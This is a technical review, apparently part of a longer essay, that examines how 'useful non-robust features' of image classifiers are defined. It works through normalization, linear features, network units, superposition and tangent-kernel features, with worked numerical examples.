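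Mouton and colleagues make a similar choice for their medical images. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, because some classes are much more common than others. On chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia, blind guessing has a balanced accuracy of 50% whatever the base rate, and their network trained only on non-robust features reaches 81.62%. Datasets with equally common classes need the same care if each class is coded against all the others, because the base rate is then 10% with ten classes.

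### Outliers and clipping

Averages are sensitive to extreme values even when the labels are equally common. Let a feature equal the label, +1 or −1, on every clean picture, so that it has mean zero, unit variance and usefulness 1. Suppose an attacker can drive it to −100 times the label on 2% of the pictures and cannot affect the rest. The robust usefulness is

0.98 · 1 + 0.02 · (−100) = 0.98 − 2 = −1.02

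so this is a useful non-robust feature, even though its sign stays correct on 98% of the pictures under attack. Now clip the feature, which means replacing every value above 1 by 1 and every value below −1 by −1. Its clean values and its robust accuracy stay the same, but the robust usefulness becomes 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Any value beyond −49 times the label on those 2% of pictures would be enough to make the unclipped figure negative.

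Extreme values can also make a feature count as robust when an attacker can reverse its sign on most pictures. Suppose a feature equals 10 times the label on 20% of the pictures and the label itself on the other 80%, and the attacker reverses its sign on that 80%. After the attack, the label times the feature averages 0.2 · 10 − 0.8 · 1 = 1.2. Dividing by the standard deviation of 4.56 gives 0.26, so the feature counts as robust. Clipping the feature to the range from −1 to 1 lowers the average to −0.6, so it no longer counts as robust.

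A single classifier has several outputs that could serve as its feature. Many networks with two labels first compute a logit, a number without upper or lower limit. A fixed formula turns it into a probability between 0 and 1, and the sign of the logit gives the hard label. All three give the same predictions. Suppose the labels are equally common and the logit is 2 times the label on every clean picture, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.88. Adversary A can drive the logit to −20 times the label on 20% of the pictures and to 1 times the label on the rest. Adversary B can push it to −0.2 times the label on 60% of the pictures and cannot affect the rest. After centring and scaling, the robust usefulness of each output is:

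| Adversary | Robust accuracy | Logit | Probability | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −1.60 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | 0.34 | 0.32 | −0.20 |

Against A, the logit is a non-robust feature, while the probability and the hard label are robust. Against B, only the hard label is non-robust. The logit column mainly reflects how far the adversary can push the score, while the hard-label column reflects only whether the score crosses zero. Each column is a reasonable measure, but whether a network "relies on a non-robust feature" depends on which output we use.

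Benz and colleagues restate the 2019 definitions for individual features without centring or scaling, then extend them to a whole network. They use the hard label, measuring the network's usefulness by clean accuracy and its robust usefulness by robust accuracy. As the two adversaries show, accuracy is a different quantity from the average in the restated definition. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, also drop the normalization, but keep the classifier's output between −1 and 1. This prevents outliers in the output, but not necessarily in the penultimate-layer units, which are the features in their version.

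Training has a related problem, because it minimises an average loss while the goal is few errors. On clean data, the commonly used logistic and hinge losses are calibrated, which roughly means that bringing the loss at an input close to its minimum also brings the error there close to its minimum. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, prove that no convex loss, including these two, is calibrated under attack. The difficulty arises where the two labels are equally likely, because a convex loss is then lowest at a score of zero. Scores close to zero can be positive at one input and negative at a neighbouring one, so the adversary can produce an error for either label.

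Clipping a loss does not by itself make it calibrated under attack. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) shows this for the ramp loss, which is flat beyond a certain score in both directions and so ignores outliers, though a shifted version is calibrated. Ilyas and colleagues call it straightforward to replace their linear loss with a logistic or hinge loss. The formulas are easy to change, but the new loss does not guarantee that a low adversarial loss means few errors under attack.

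A measure that uses only the order of the scores depends much less on shift, scale and outliers. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random positive picture scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Logits and probabilities put the pictures in the same order, and the same perturbation is worst for both, so they always give the same area. Mouton and colleagues report the area as a check on balanced accuracy and find the same overall trends. Under attack by either adversary A or adversary B, the area is 0.64, so the logit and the probability are robust to both by this measure. But the area is a poor guide to accuracy at a fixed threshold, which is 80% under A and 40% under B.

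### Moving the normalization into the definitions

The footnote in which Ilyas and colleagues say that one can remove the restriction by shifting and scaling the definitions is literally correct. One can admit f as it stands and require

E[ y · (f(x) − μ) ] ≥ ρ · σ

for usefulness, and the same with the worst perturbation and γ for robust usefulness. Every feature then gets the same verdict as before. But μ and σ are still there, so the normalization has only moved from the features to the definitions. As a description of scaling, "for convenience" is fair as long as only signs matter. Centring is a convenience only when the labels are equally common, as they are in the theoretical model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, where each label has probability one half. The footnote also leaves open whether the mean and variance should come from clean or attacked data, and whether to limit extreme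 values.

Later versions mostly drop the normalization without adjusting the definitions. Springer and colleagues do so for penultimate-layer units, and with two equally common labels, only the thresholds lose their meaning. The change matters more for Crawford and colleagues, who let a feature have one output for each class and define its usefulness as the average output for the correct class. Adding a constant c to all of the outputs raises both the usefulness and the robust usefulness by c, even when every class is equally common. If the outputs are probabilities, the robust usefulness cannot be negative, so no network's probability output can be a useful non-robust feature in the 2019 sense, even if an adversary can change every one of its predictions.

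## Linear features

Linear functions are the simplest restricted feature class. A linear feature is a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the input, like the ears and texture features of the four pictures. It cannot jump at isolated points or rise in a spike, so neither of the constructions that gave every useful feature a non-robust twin works here. Some linear features are still non-robust, as Goh showed with a formula short enough to derive in full.

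### Goh's decomposition

Let a be the list of weights, and suppose that the inputs have mean zero. The normalized linear feature is

f(x) = a·x / ‖a‖_Σ, with ‖a‖_Σ = √(aᵀΣa) and Σ = E[xxᵀ]

The weighted sum is written a·x, and the matrix Σ describes how the input coordinates vary together over the data. The data-weighted norm ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of a·x, because aᵀΣa equals E[(a·x)²].

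Because f is linear, a perturbation δ simply adds its own contribution:

y · f(x + δ) = y · f(x) + y · f(δ)

The adversary cannot affect the first term and wants the second as low as possible. The label makes no difference to how low it can go, because −δ is allowed whenever δ is. The lowest value of a·δ within the budget is −ε‖a‖_*, where the dual norm ‖a‖_* is the largest value that a·δ can reach when δ has size at most 1. Averaging over the data gives

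robust usefulness = E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ

The first term is the ordinary usefulness. The second, which Goh calls the feature's non-robustness, grows with the budget and with the size of the weights relative to how much the weighted sum varies on clean data. The fraction is the feature's slope, which is L in the earlier bound.

The dual norm depends on how the budget is measured. For an L2 budget, the dual is also the L2 norm, and the best attack moves the input along the weight vector. For a max-norm budget, the dual is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. Multiplying it by the budget gives the same ε·m·n that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain why small changes add up. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses the dual norm to remove the adversary's search from training, because the worst error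 on an example is its clean error plus the budget times the dual norm of the weights.

The penalty doesn't involve the labels and is the same for every input, so an attack cannot produce the outliers that distorted robust usefulness in the previous section.

For an L2 budget and equally common labels, the formula also has a geometric reading. Let D be the average of y · (a·x) after the weights have been scaled to length 1, and let s be the standard deviation of a·x for the same weights. Then

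usefulness = D / s and robust usefulness = (D − ε) / s

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, call D the adversarial distance. It is the average distance of the data from the classification boundary, with distances for misclassified inputs counted as negative. They show that D equals half the distance between the two class means times cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the line joining the means. A linear feature is robust when D exceeds ε, so for given class means and ε, robustness depends only on θ, while the spread s determines how useful the feature is.

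A non-robust feature of usefulness ρ must therefore have s below ε/ρ. If the spread of the data is at least ε/ρ in every direction, the linear class contains no such feature. Whether non-robust features exist thus depends on the dataset, which is an improvement on the class of all functions, where the answer was the same for every informative dataset.

### Three coordinates

Suppose that the two labels are equally common, the L2 budget is 0.2 and each input consists of three numbers, with independent bell-shaped noise:

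- x₁ = y + noise with standard deviation 1
- x₂ = 0.1·y + noise with standard deviation 0.05
- x₃ = pure noise with standard deviation 0.01

The variance of x₁ is 1 + 1 = 2, so its usefulness is 1/√2 = 0.707 and its penalty is 0.2/√2 = 0.141. The variance of x₂ is 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125. The table also gives the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the label from the feature's sign.

| Feature | Usefulness | Penalty | Robust usefulness | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
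|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.707 | 0.141 | 0.566 | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| x₂ | 0.894 | 1.789 | −0.894 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| x₃ | 0 | 20 | −20 | 50% | 0% |
| x₁ + 10·x₃ | 0.705 | 1.418 | −0.712 | 84.0% | 15.7% |

The feature x₂ is the kind the 2019 paper describes, highly predictive and easily reversed. The feature in the last row, x₁ + 10·x₃, has a correlation of 0.9975 with x₁ on clean data and is almost as accurate as x₁, but its robust usefulness is close to that of x₂. The weight of 10 on x₃ adds only 0.01 to the variance of the sum, while it raises the length of the weight vector from 1 to about 10.

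The attack on x₂ moves that coordinate of a typical positive input from 0.1 to −0.1, the centre of the other class. The attack on x₁ + 10·x₃ changes x₁ by only 0.02 and uses nearly all of its budget to move x₃ 20 standard deviations from its mean. This second attack leaves the input looking no more like the other class than before, and no unaltered input is near the result. But the definition depends only on D and s, and D is about 0.1 for both features because both point 84.3 degrees away from the line between the class means.

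Even the decomposition of a robust classifier into fragile parts carries over from the class of all functions, since

x₁ = ½ · (x₁ + 10·x₃) + ½ · (x₁ − 10·x₃)

and each bracket is a useful non-robust linear feature.

### Near-empty directions

What makes this possible is a direction in which the data hardly vary compared with the budget. Take any robust linear feature with usefulness ρ, and a direction that is unrelated both to the label and to the feature. Let s be the standard deviation of the data in that direction. One can always add enough weight on it to make the robust usefulness negative while keeping the correlation with the original feature at

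1 / √(1 + (ρ·s/ε)²)

For x₁ and x₃ this correlation is 0.9994, and a weight of 5 on x₃ is enough. If s is zero, the correlation is exactly 1. The linear class then contains a second feature perfectly correlated with the first, and its weight on the direction with no variance can be arbitrarily large.

Tanay and Griffin made a similar point about classifiers in an earlier paper, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). They tilt a boundary towards a direction in which the data have a millionth as much variance as in the other direction. Increasing the tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classification of only 0.2% of normally distributed data, but brings the boundary much closer to every input. They conclude that whenever the data have directions of low variance, every linear boundary can be tilted so that it performs almost as well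 but has adversarial examples of any desired strength.

Photographs vary little along many directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) measures this in image datasets using principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. In CIFAR-10, the first 98 of the 3,072 components account for 90% of the variance and the first 216 account for 95%, which leaves 5% for the other 2,856.

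As a rough calculation, if colour values run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is about right for CIFAR-10, the total variance is 192 and the average standard deviation in the last 2,856 directions is 0.058. With the L2 budget of 0.25 that Benz and colleagues used, a robust feature of usefulness 0.5 would then have a non-robust near-copy with a correlation of 0.993, provided the direction used to make the copy is unrelated to the label and the feature. The directions with the least variance allow far closer copies. The objection that the definition reveals little about the data therefore still applies to linear features, at least for images.

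### Trucks, frogs and two constructions

Goh applied the decomposition to the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10, using the two classes as labels. The features were the singular vectors of the data, which are perpendicular directions, like principal components. For an L2 adversary, the penalty for a singular vector is ε divided by the standard deviation of the data in that direction. Goh could therefore plot each vector as a point, with the logarithm of its usefulness on one axis and the logarithm of its standard deviation, as a measure of robustness, on the other.

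In the plot, high-frequency features, which are patterns that change quickly from pixel to pixel, are less useful and less robust. Useful non-robust features are "conspicuously absent". But the singular vectors are only a tiny class of linear features, because any weighted sum of them is also linear. Goh built useful non-robust features from such sums in two ways.

One of Goh's constructions is an ensemble. Goh discarded every singular vector above a certain level of robustness, gave each remaining one the sign that makes it correlate positively with the label, and normalized their sum. Suppose k vectors remain, each with usefulness u and the same standard deviation s. Because singular vectors are uncorrelated on the data, the normalized sum has usefulness √k · u, while its penalty stays at ε/s. A hundred features with a usefulness of 0.05 each therefore combine into one with a usefulness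 of 0.5 and the same penalty. Goh considers this the construction closest in spirit to what Ilyas and colleagues meant.

The other is a mixture of a robust useful feature and a non-robust useless one:

(1 − α) · a_non-robust + α · a_robust

followed by normalization. The feature x₁ + 10·x₃ is an instance, with x₃ as the useless part and α = 1/11. Goh calls this "cross contamination" and regards it as a flaw in the definition. Goh's verdict was that no succinct definition yet separated the two cases.

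In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues make the same concession about mixtures as the 2019 paper, and explain that they designed the framework to describe and predict the outcomes of their experiments. They also welcome Goh's experiments as further evidence that useful non-robust features exist. However, the plot is evidence against such features among the individual singular vectors. The ensemble supports their claim, but only if sums of singular vectors count as features.

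### Which features a classifier needs

The linear class may contain a mixture that no good classifier benefits from using. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a theoretical model of two Gaussian classes with means ±μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ_*. The three coordinates are an example of this model. The maximum-likelihood classifier has weights Σ_*⁻¹μ, which here are 1, 40 and 0. It relies heavily on x₂ and ignores x₃, with a clean accuracy of 98.7% and a robust accuracy of 9%.

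In this model, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The adversary's perturbation is limited in ordinary L2 distance, but the classifier's decision depends on distance in standard deviations of the data, so a short L2 step along x₂ is a long one for the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the noise is spread equally over all directions. They also show that robust training keeps the class centres but blends the learned covariance with the identity matrix, as if the low-variance directions were noisier than they are. With a blending parameter of 0.04, chosen for illustration, the weights on x₁ and x₂ in the example change from 1 and 40 to about 0.9 and 1.9.

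*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) avoids mixtures by fixing the features in advance. It generates the labels from a known weight vector and measures usefulness and robustness only for that vector and for blocks of its coordinates. The adversary has its own geometry and may be able to perturb inputs further in some directions than in others. Strong enough adversarial training entirely removes the effect of attacks concentrated on directions that are on average unrelated to the labels. If the attack concentrates on the direction that determines the labels, defending against it reduces clean accuracy, and some intermediate strength of training works best.

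This suggests a way to tell the cases apart by measuring how accuracy changes when the fragile part is removed. Dropping x₃ from x₁ + 10·x₃ slightly improves its accuracy, whereas dropping x₂ from the maximum-likelihood classifier lowers its accuracy from 98.7% to 84.1%. As a definition, however, the test requires knowing which part is fragile. Tanner and colleagues know because they wrote the process that generates the labels. For photographs we have no such process, and a feature is a single weight vector that one can split into parts in infinitely many ways.

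### A minimum-norm rule

Another remedy would be to keep, among all linear features with the same values on the data, only the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm. This is the linear version of judging each feature by the most robust feature with the same values. For example, if x₃ were always zero, x₁ + 10·x₃ and x₁ would have the same values, and the rule would drop the unneeded weight on x₃ and keep x₁.

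But x₃ varies a little, so no other linear feature has the same values as x₁ + 10·x₃, and the rule as stated doesn't replace it. The rule would have to allow replacement by any nearly identical feature, say one with a correlation of at least 0.99. This gives the desired answer in the example, because x₁ + 10·x₃ has a robust feature within that limit, while the closest robust linear feature to x₂ has a correlation of only 0.88 with it. The limit is a free choice, though. If the standard deviation of x₃ were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the closest robust feature to x₁ + 10·x₃ would have a correlation of 0.96 with it, and x₁ + 10·x₃ would again count as a non-robust feature.

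The rule also has to use the norm that matches the adversary. Suppose one number in the input is z, with unit variance and usefulness 0.7, and a hundred others each equal 0.1·z. We can recover z by putting a weight of 1 on the first number, or by putting 0.5 on the first and 0.05 on each of the others, which is the solution with the smallest L2 norm. Under a max-norm budget of 0.2, the first solution has a robust usefulness of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the second has 0.7 − 0.2 · 5.5 = −0.4. Ribeiro and colleagues make the general point for regression that solutions with a minimal L2 norm can be vulnerable to max-norm attacks, and their upper bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

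They also prove that a minimum-norm rule amounts to a form of adversarial training. When there are more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the one with the smallest dual norm is a solution of adversarial training for every budget up to a threshold that one can compute from the data. If the rule were adopted, the adversary would determine which features exist as well as which are robust, whereas in the 2019 framework it determines only which are robust.

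Even the right norm gives the wrong answer if the inputs are rescaled in the wrong way. For linear classifiers that separate handwritten 3s from 7s, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* shows that a penalty on the L2 norm of the weights controls the tilt of the boundary. The angle between the weight vector and the line joining the class means is about 5% of a right angle with a strong penalty and 92% with a weak one. The penalty fails when every pixel is first rescaled to unit variance, which gives 95%, or when the principal components are, a step known as whitening, which gives essentially 100%. After such rescaling, weight on a direction with little variance adds little to the norm. For example, if x₁ and x₃ were divided by their standard deviations, the mixture's weights would have a norm of 1.418, compared with 1.414 for x₁ alone.

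In the 2018 article, Tanay and Griffin found the lowest test error on handwritten digits at an intermediate penalty on large weights. Stronger penalties remove tilts that improve the classifier's predictions on new pictures. In the three coordinates, that would mean losing x₂, the kind of feature the definition was written to describe.

Ordinary training does not follow the minimum-norm rule. Melamed and colleagues study two-layer networks trained on data that lie entirely in a linear subspace. In directions perpendicular to the subspace, the gradient of the first-layer weights is zero, so the weights keep their random initial values. Melamed and colleagues prove that the network's output therefore has a large slope in these directions and that, under further conditions, a small step in such a direction flips the prediction. Starting from smaller random weights or penalising the L2 norm reduces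 the effect. A minimum-norm rule would exclude these functions, even though trained networks compute them, and would therefore attribute the weakness to the training and not to the data, which is what Nakkiran wanted from a definition.

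## Features taken from a trained network

In most experimental work, the features come from a trained network rather than from a class of functions chosen in advance. They are usually the units of the penultimate layer, as in the work of Ilyas and colleagues and of Springer and colleagues. In the voting model, each unit then has one vote.

This restriction usefully leaves finitely many functions to test, such as the 2,048 penultimate-layer units of a ResNet-50. It also rules out twins, because the network fixes each unit's values away from the data. And it is no longer true by definition that a vulnerable classifier relies on a useful non-robust feature, because the classifier's final answer is not one of its own penultimate-layer units.

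Ilyas and colleagues needed such a list to build what they call a robustified training set. They took an adversarially trained network and wrote g(x) for its penultimate-layer activations on a picture x. For each training picture x, they searched for a picture x′ that makes ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ as small as possible, starting from a training picture chosen at random, regardless of the label of x. Ordinary training on the new pictures gave good accuracy with and without an attack. When they took g from a normally trained network instead, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness.

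The stated aim was for every feature the network used to be as useful on the new pictures as before, and for every other feature to have zero usefulness. No dataset can do this if all functions count as features. The sum of two units is not a unit, so its usefulness would have to be zero. But its usefulness before rescaling is the sum of the two units' usefulness, which cannot be zero if both units are useful. The aim makes sense only if "every other feature" excludes functions of the units.

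When features are defined as the units of a trained network, whether a feature is robust is a fact about that network. A normally trained and an adversarially trained network can learn different units from the same CIFAR-10 pictures, and the units of one are little evidence of what else the pictures contain. Springer and colleagues accept this and introduce a separate term for what is in the inputs. A "pattern" is any set of inputs, such as all images that contain a stop sign, and a feature responds to patterns. But the set of inputs on which a unit has a high activation is always a pattern in this sense, so the term is as permissive as the class of all functions. Their hypothesis is more specific. They propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers.

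Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, use "feature" with the same ambiguity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the "vehicle" sense, meaning something inside the network, from the "content" sense, meaning what it represents. The claim that a unit is fragile is about a vehicle, so it doesn't imply that the data contain a fragile pattern.

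### Changing the coordinates

A list of robust and non-robust units depends on how one writes the network down, even when the list is meant only to describe that network. The classifier's score is w·g(x) + b, where g(x) is the vector of penultimate activations and w is the vector of final weights. For any invertible matrix M, replacing g(x) by M·g(x) and w by (M⁻¹)ᵀ·w leaves the score unchanged for every input. The classifier keeps its accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial examples, but its penultimate units are now different functions.

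Suppose the labels are equally common and a layer has two units with mean zero. The unit u₁ has standard deviation 1 and usefulness 0.7, and an adversary can push it at most 0.1 in the wrong direction. The unit u₂ has standard deviation 0.05 and is unrelated to both the label and u₁, and the adversary can push it by 0.5 in either direction while also pushing u₁. The classifier outputs u₁. We can rewrite the layer with v₁ = u₁ + 10·u₂ and v₂ = u₂, and the same output is then v₁ − 10·v₂.

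| Function | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| u₂ | 0 | −10 |
| v₁ = u₁ + 10·u₂ | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| v₂ = u₂ | 0 | −10 |
| Output, v₁ − 10·v₂ | 0.70 | 0.60 |

In the new coordinates, a robust classifier consists entirely of units that fail under attack. The attack on v₁ moves u₂, and the term −10·v₂ cancels that movement exactly.

A classifier can also be fragile when it uses only robust features. Among the three coordinates of the previous section, x₁ was robust and x₂ fragile. Suppose a layer has two units, x₁ + x₂ and x₁, and the classifier outputs the first minus the second. Both units are robust, with robust usefulness 0.55 and 0.57, but the classifier's output is x₂, which is fragile. So the share of robust units in a layer does not determine whether the classifier built on them is robust.

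M can be an ordinary matrix, such as a rotation. Rotating u₁ and u₂ by 60 degrees gives a unit 0.5·u₁ + 0.87·u₂ with usefulness 0.70 and robust usefulness −0.27. A rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged, so the usual penalty on large weights is the same for both pairs.

Counting every weighted sum of units as a feature would remove the dependence on M, since the set of all such sums is the same in any coordinates. This is the linear class again, applied to activations instead of pixels, and it again includes mixtures such as u₁ + 10·u₂.

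### When the units are special

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the same cancelling matrices in *Toy Models of Superposition* to explain why we shouldn't expect the individual coordinates of a word embedding (the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word) to mean anything. They say such a layer has no privileged basis. Some layers do have one, because the architecture treats each coordinate separately, usually by applying an activation function to it.

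The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If u₁ and u₂ are 1 and −1 before the ReLU, they are 1 and 0 after it. Applying the change of coordinates after the ReLU gives v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0. Applying it before the ReLU gives −9 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 0 and 0. The results differ, so this change of coordinates cannot be moved from one side of the ReLU to the other. The only changes that can be moved are reordering the units or multiplying each by a positive number.

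This makes the units of many image classifiers more plausible as features than arbitrary directions are. In a ResNet, each penultimate unit is the average of a ReLU output over the positions in the image. Language models and many recent image models are transformers. According to Elhage and colleagues, the main stream of activations between a transformer's layers has no privileged basis, but the neurons inside its MLP blocks do. They add that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with units but does not guarantee it.

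The claim also depends on the architecture. One can insert a linear layer that computes M after the last ReLU and undo M in the final weights. This changes the penultimate layer but not the function the network computes. If features are penultimate units, one of these two networks may therefore rely on non-robust features while the other does not.

### Three working definitions of a feature

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature". One is any function of the input, for which they cite Ilyas and colleagues. They object that this definition misses something about the features they observe in networks, which seem to be basic building blocks that form reliably across models. "Cat" and "car" are two features, whereas cat+car and cat−car look like mixtures. Goh made the same complaint about mixtures of robust and fragile linear features, but based it on robustness rather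 than meaning.

Another option is to define features as properties that people can understand. "Toy Models of Superposition" rejects this because a protein-folding program might find an important chemical structure that nobody understands at first. The definition would also exclude nearly all non-robust features, since Ilyas and colleagues describe them as incomprehensible to humans.

Elhage and colleagues had in mind a definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. This would exclude twins, which no training procedure would find, and probably most mixtures. Whether it would include the fragile patterns in photographs is an empirical question, which is an improvement. They point out that the definition helps with features such as curve detectors, which get their own neurons in many vision models, but is of little use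 for features that researchers only suspect a network of representing. They also call it slightly circular and warn against settling on any definition too early.

Researchers have not settled on one meaning of "feature" since. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current meanings: individual neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a learned dictionary of directions, and components of a circuit. The dictionary meaning is now the most common. All four refer to something inside a particular model.

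### Fragility from crowding

The preference for dictionaries comes from the superposition hypothesis, which says that networks represent more features than their layers have dimensions. They can do this if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. Let the directions d₁, d₂ and so on have length 1, and let a layer hold the sum of aᵢ·dᵢ, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i. Reading off feature j gives

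aⱼ + Σ aᵢ·(dᵢ·dⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The sum is interference, which stays small on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at once, but an adversary can change all the features together. If the L2 budget applies to the list of strengths, the adversary can move the reading √(1 + Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²) times as far as it could without any overlap. For 400 other directions with an overlap of 0.1 each, that is √5, or about 2.2 times as far.

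This suggests a different source of fragility from the one in the 2019 paper. The network's reading of a feature could be fragile because of the crowding, even if the feature is robust by itself. Elhage and colleagues cite Goh's work on linear features and ask whether useful non-robust features might be an artifact of superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability on small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the packing. For real images, they compared versions of ResNet-18 trained against attacks with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that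 rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks better, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated 126 of the learned directions on average, and a strongly attacked one activated 351. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so the real-image results cannot show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

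Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use each class's weight vector in the final classifier as a feature, so they don't have to discover the features. The product of this vector with the activations is the class's score. In synthetic tasks with three times as many classes as hidden dimensions, attacks found by search pointed in almost the same direction as those predicted from the weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

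The change-of-coordinates argument affects this approach less. Changing coordinates by M leaves the class scores the same but changes the overlaps between weight vectors, unless M is a rotation. A description of fragility as interference could therefore, in principle, be an effect of the coordinates. But in the synthetic networks, training made the direction that writes a class into the hidden layer nearly equal to the direction that reads it out. This fixes the coordinates up to a rotation, which leaves the overlaps unchanged.

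*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with the robust/non-robust distinction by labelling the features in advance. Of 100 input features, 30 were "robust", with their values multiplied by 6, and 70 were "non-robust", with their values multiplied by 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested.

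The agreement is perfect, but the design makes it nearly inevitable. The adversary's budget was a tenth of the average input's length. By a rough calculation, that budget is about 0.9 or more in this dataset. Non-robust features never exceeded 0.2, so the adversary could erase or invent any of them. The networks also reconstructed their inputs instead of predicting labels, so usefulness in the 2019 sense does not apply. Elimadi acknowledges that the set-up only approximates the original definitions.

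For all these small networks, the researchers listed the features before training. For photographs there is no such list, and a dictionary learned afterwards is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes six levels of claims about features. The claim that a feature's value can be decoded from the activations is weaker than the claim that its direction has been identified, and a network can allow decoding without allowing the direction to be identified.

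Decoding a feature is not enough to determine its robust usefulness. Robust usefulness depends only on the feature's values, but these include its values on attacked pictures, and researchers usually fit decoders to clean ones. The problem of twins therefore also occurs inside the network, where two decoders can agree on clean activations and disagree on attacked ones.

### Features from the tangent kernel

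*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that definitions of a feature in the interpretability literature generally lack mathematical precision, while the definition in deep learning theory is precise but hard to interpret. The theoretical definition uses the neural tangent kernel, and Tsilivis and Kempe use it to define a list of features that one can test for robustness.

Write f(x) for a network's output on input x. The gradient ∇f(x), taken with respect to the weights, lists how fast that output changes as one changes each weight. The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by multiplying their gradients:

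Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

It is large when a training step on x′ also moves the output on x a long way. In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, with suitable random starting weights and small training steps, it keeps its starting value. With a squared-error loss, one can then write down the output of the fully trained network, averaged over the random starting weights, without training anything:

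f(x) = Θ(x, X)ᵀ · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · Y

X stands for the training inputs and Y for their labels, which are +1 or −1. Θ(X, X) is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and Θ(x, X) is the list of kernel values between x and each training input.

A table of this kind splits into eigenvectors vᵢ, which are perpendicular to each other, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that measures its strength. The output then splits into a sum of functions

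fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) · (Θ(x, X)·vᵢ) · (vᵢ·Y)

and these functions are the features of Tsilivis and Kempe. Each one maps an input to a real number, as the 2019 definition requires, and there are as many of them as training pictures. Together they add up to exactly the trained network's prediction.

Linear classifiers show what the method does. Their gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself, so Θ(x, x′) is x·x′, and the features are the singular vectors of the data, each multiplied by a constant. These are the features that Goh plotted for trucks and frogs. The eigenvalue is proportional to the variance of the data in that direction, so a larger eigenvalue means a smaller penalty. For the three coordinates of the previous section, with an L2 budget of 0.2, the method gives this list:

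| Feature | Variance | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999·x₁ + 0.050·x₂ | 2.005 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 0.999·x₂ − 0.050·x₁ | 0.0075 | 0.58 | −1.74 |
| x₃ | 0.0001 | 0 | −20 |

There is one robust feature, one useful non-robust feature and one useless feature. The mixture x₁ + 10·x₃ is not on the list.

### Cars and planes

Tsilivis and Kempe applied the method to the car and airplane pictures in CIFAR-10, using a table of kernel values for 10,000 training pictures. They measured each feature's usefulness by its accuracy on held-out pictures, and its robustness by its accuracy after a one-step attack on that feature alone. A stronger attack might lower some of the robustness scores.

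They first checked that the kernel describes real networks. They trained wide two-layer networks on the same task and attacked them with perturbations computed from the kernel, without using the trained weights. These perturbations lowered accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks themselves, eventually to 0%. For such networks, the architecture and the training data are enough to compute an effective attack before training begins.

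The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. A network learns these first, because the share of fᵢ learned after time t is 1 − exp(−η·λᵢ·t), where η is the learning rate. A feature with a hundred times the eigenvalue takes a hundredth of the time to learn. Tsilivis and Kempe use this to explain why networks become more accurate and less robust during training, as the networks learn useful robust features first and useful fragile ones later.

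Tsilivis and Kempe found many useful but non-robust features among the first 100 of a fully connected and a convolutional kernel (convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over a picture). These features look like noise to people. Goh had found no such features among the singular vectors for trucks and frogs. Tsilivis and Kempe used nonlinear kernels, which may explain the difference, but they also used different classes, a max-norm budget, and accuracy instead of correlation.

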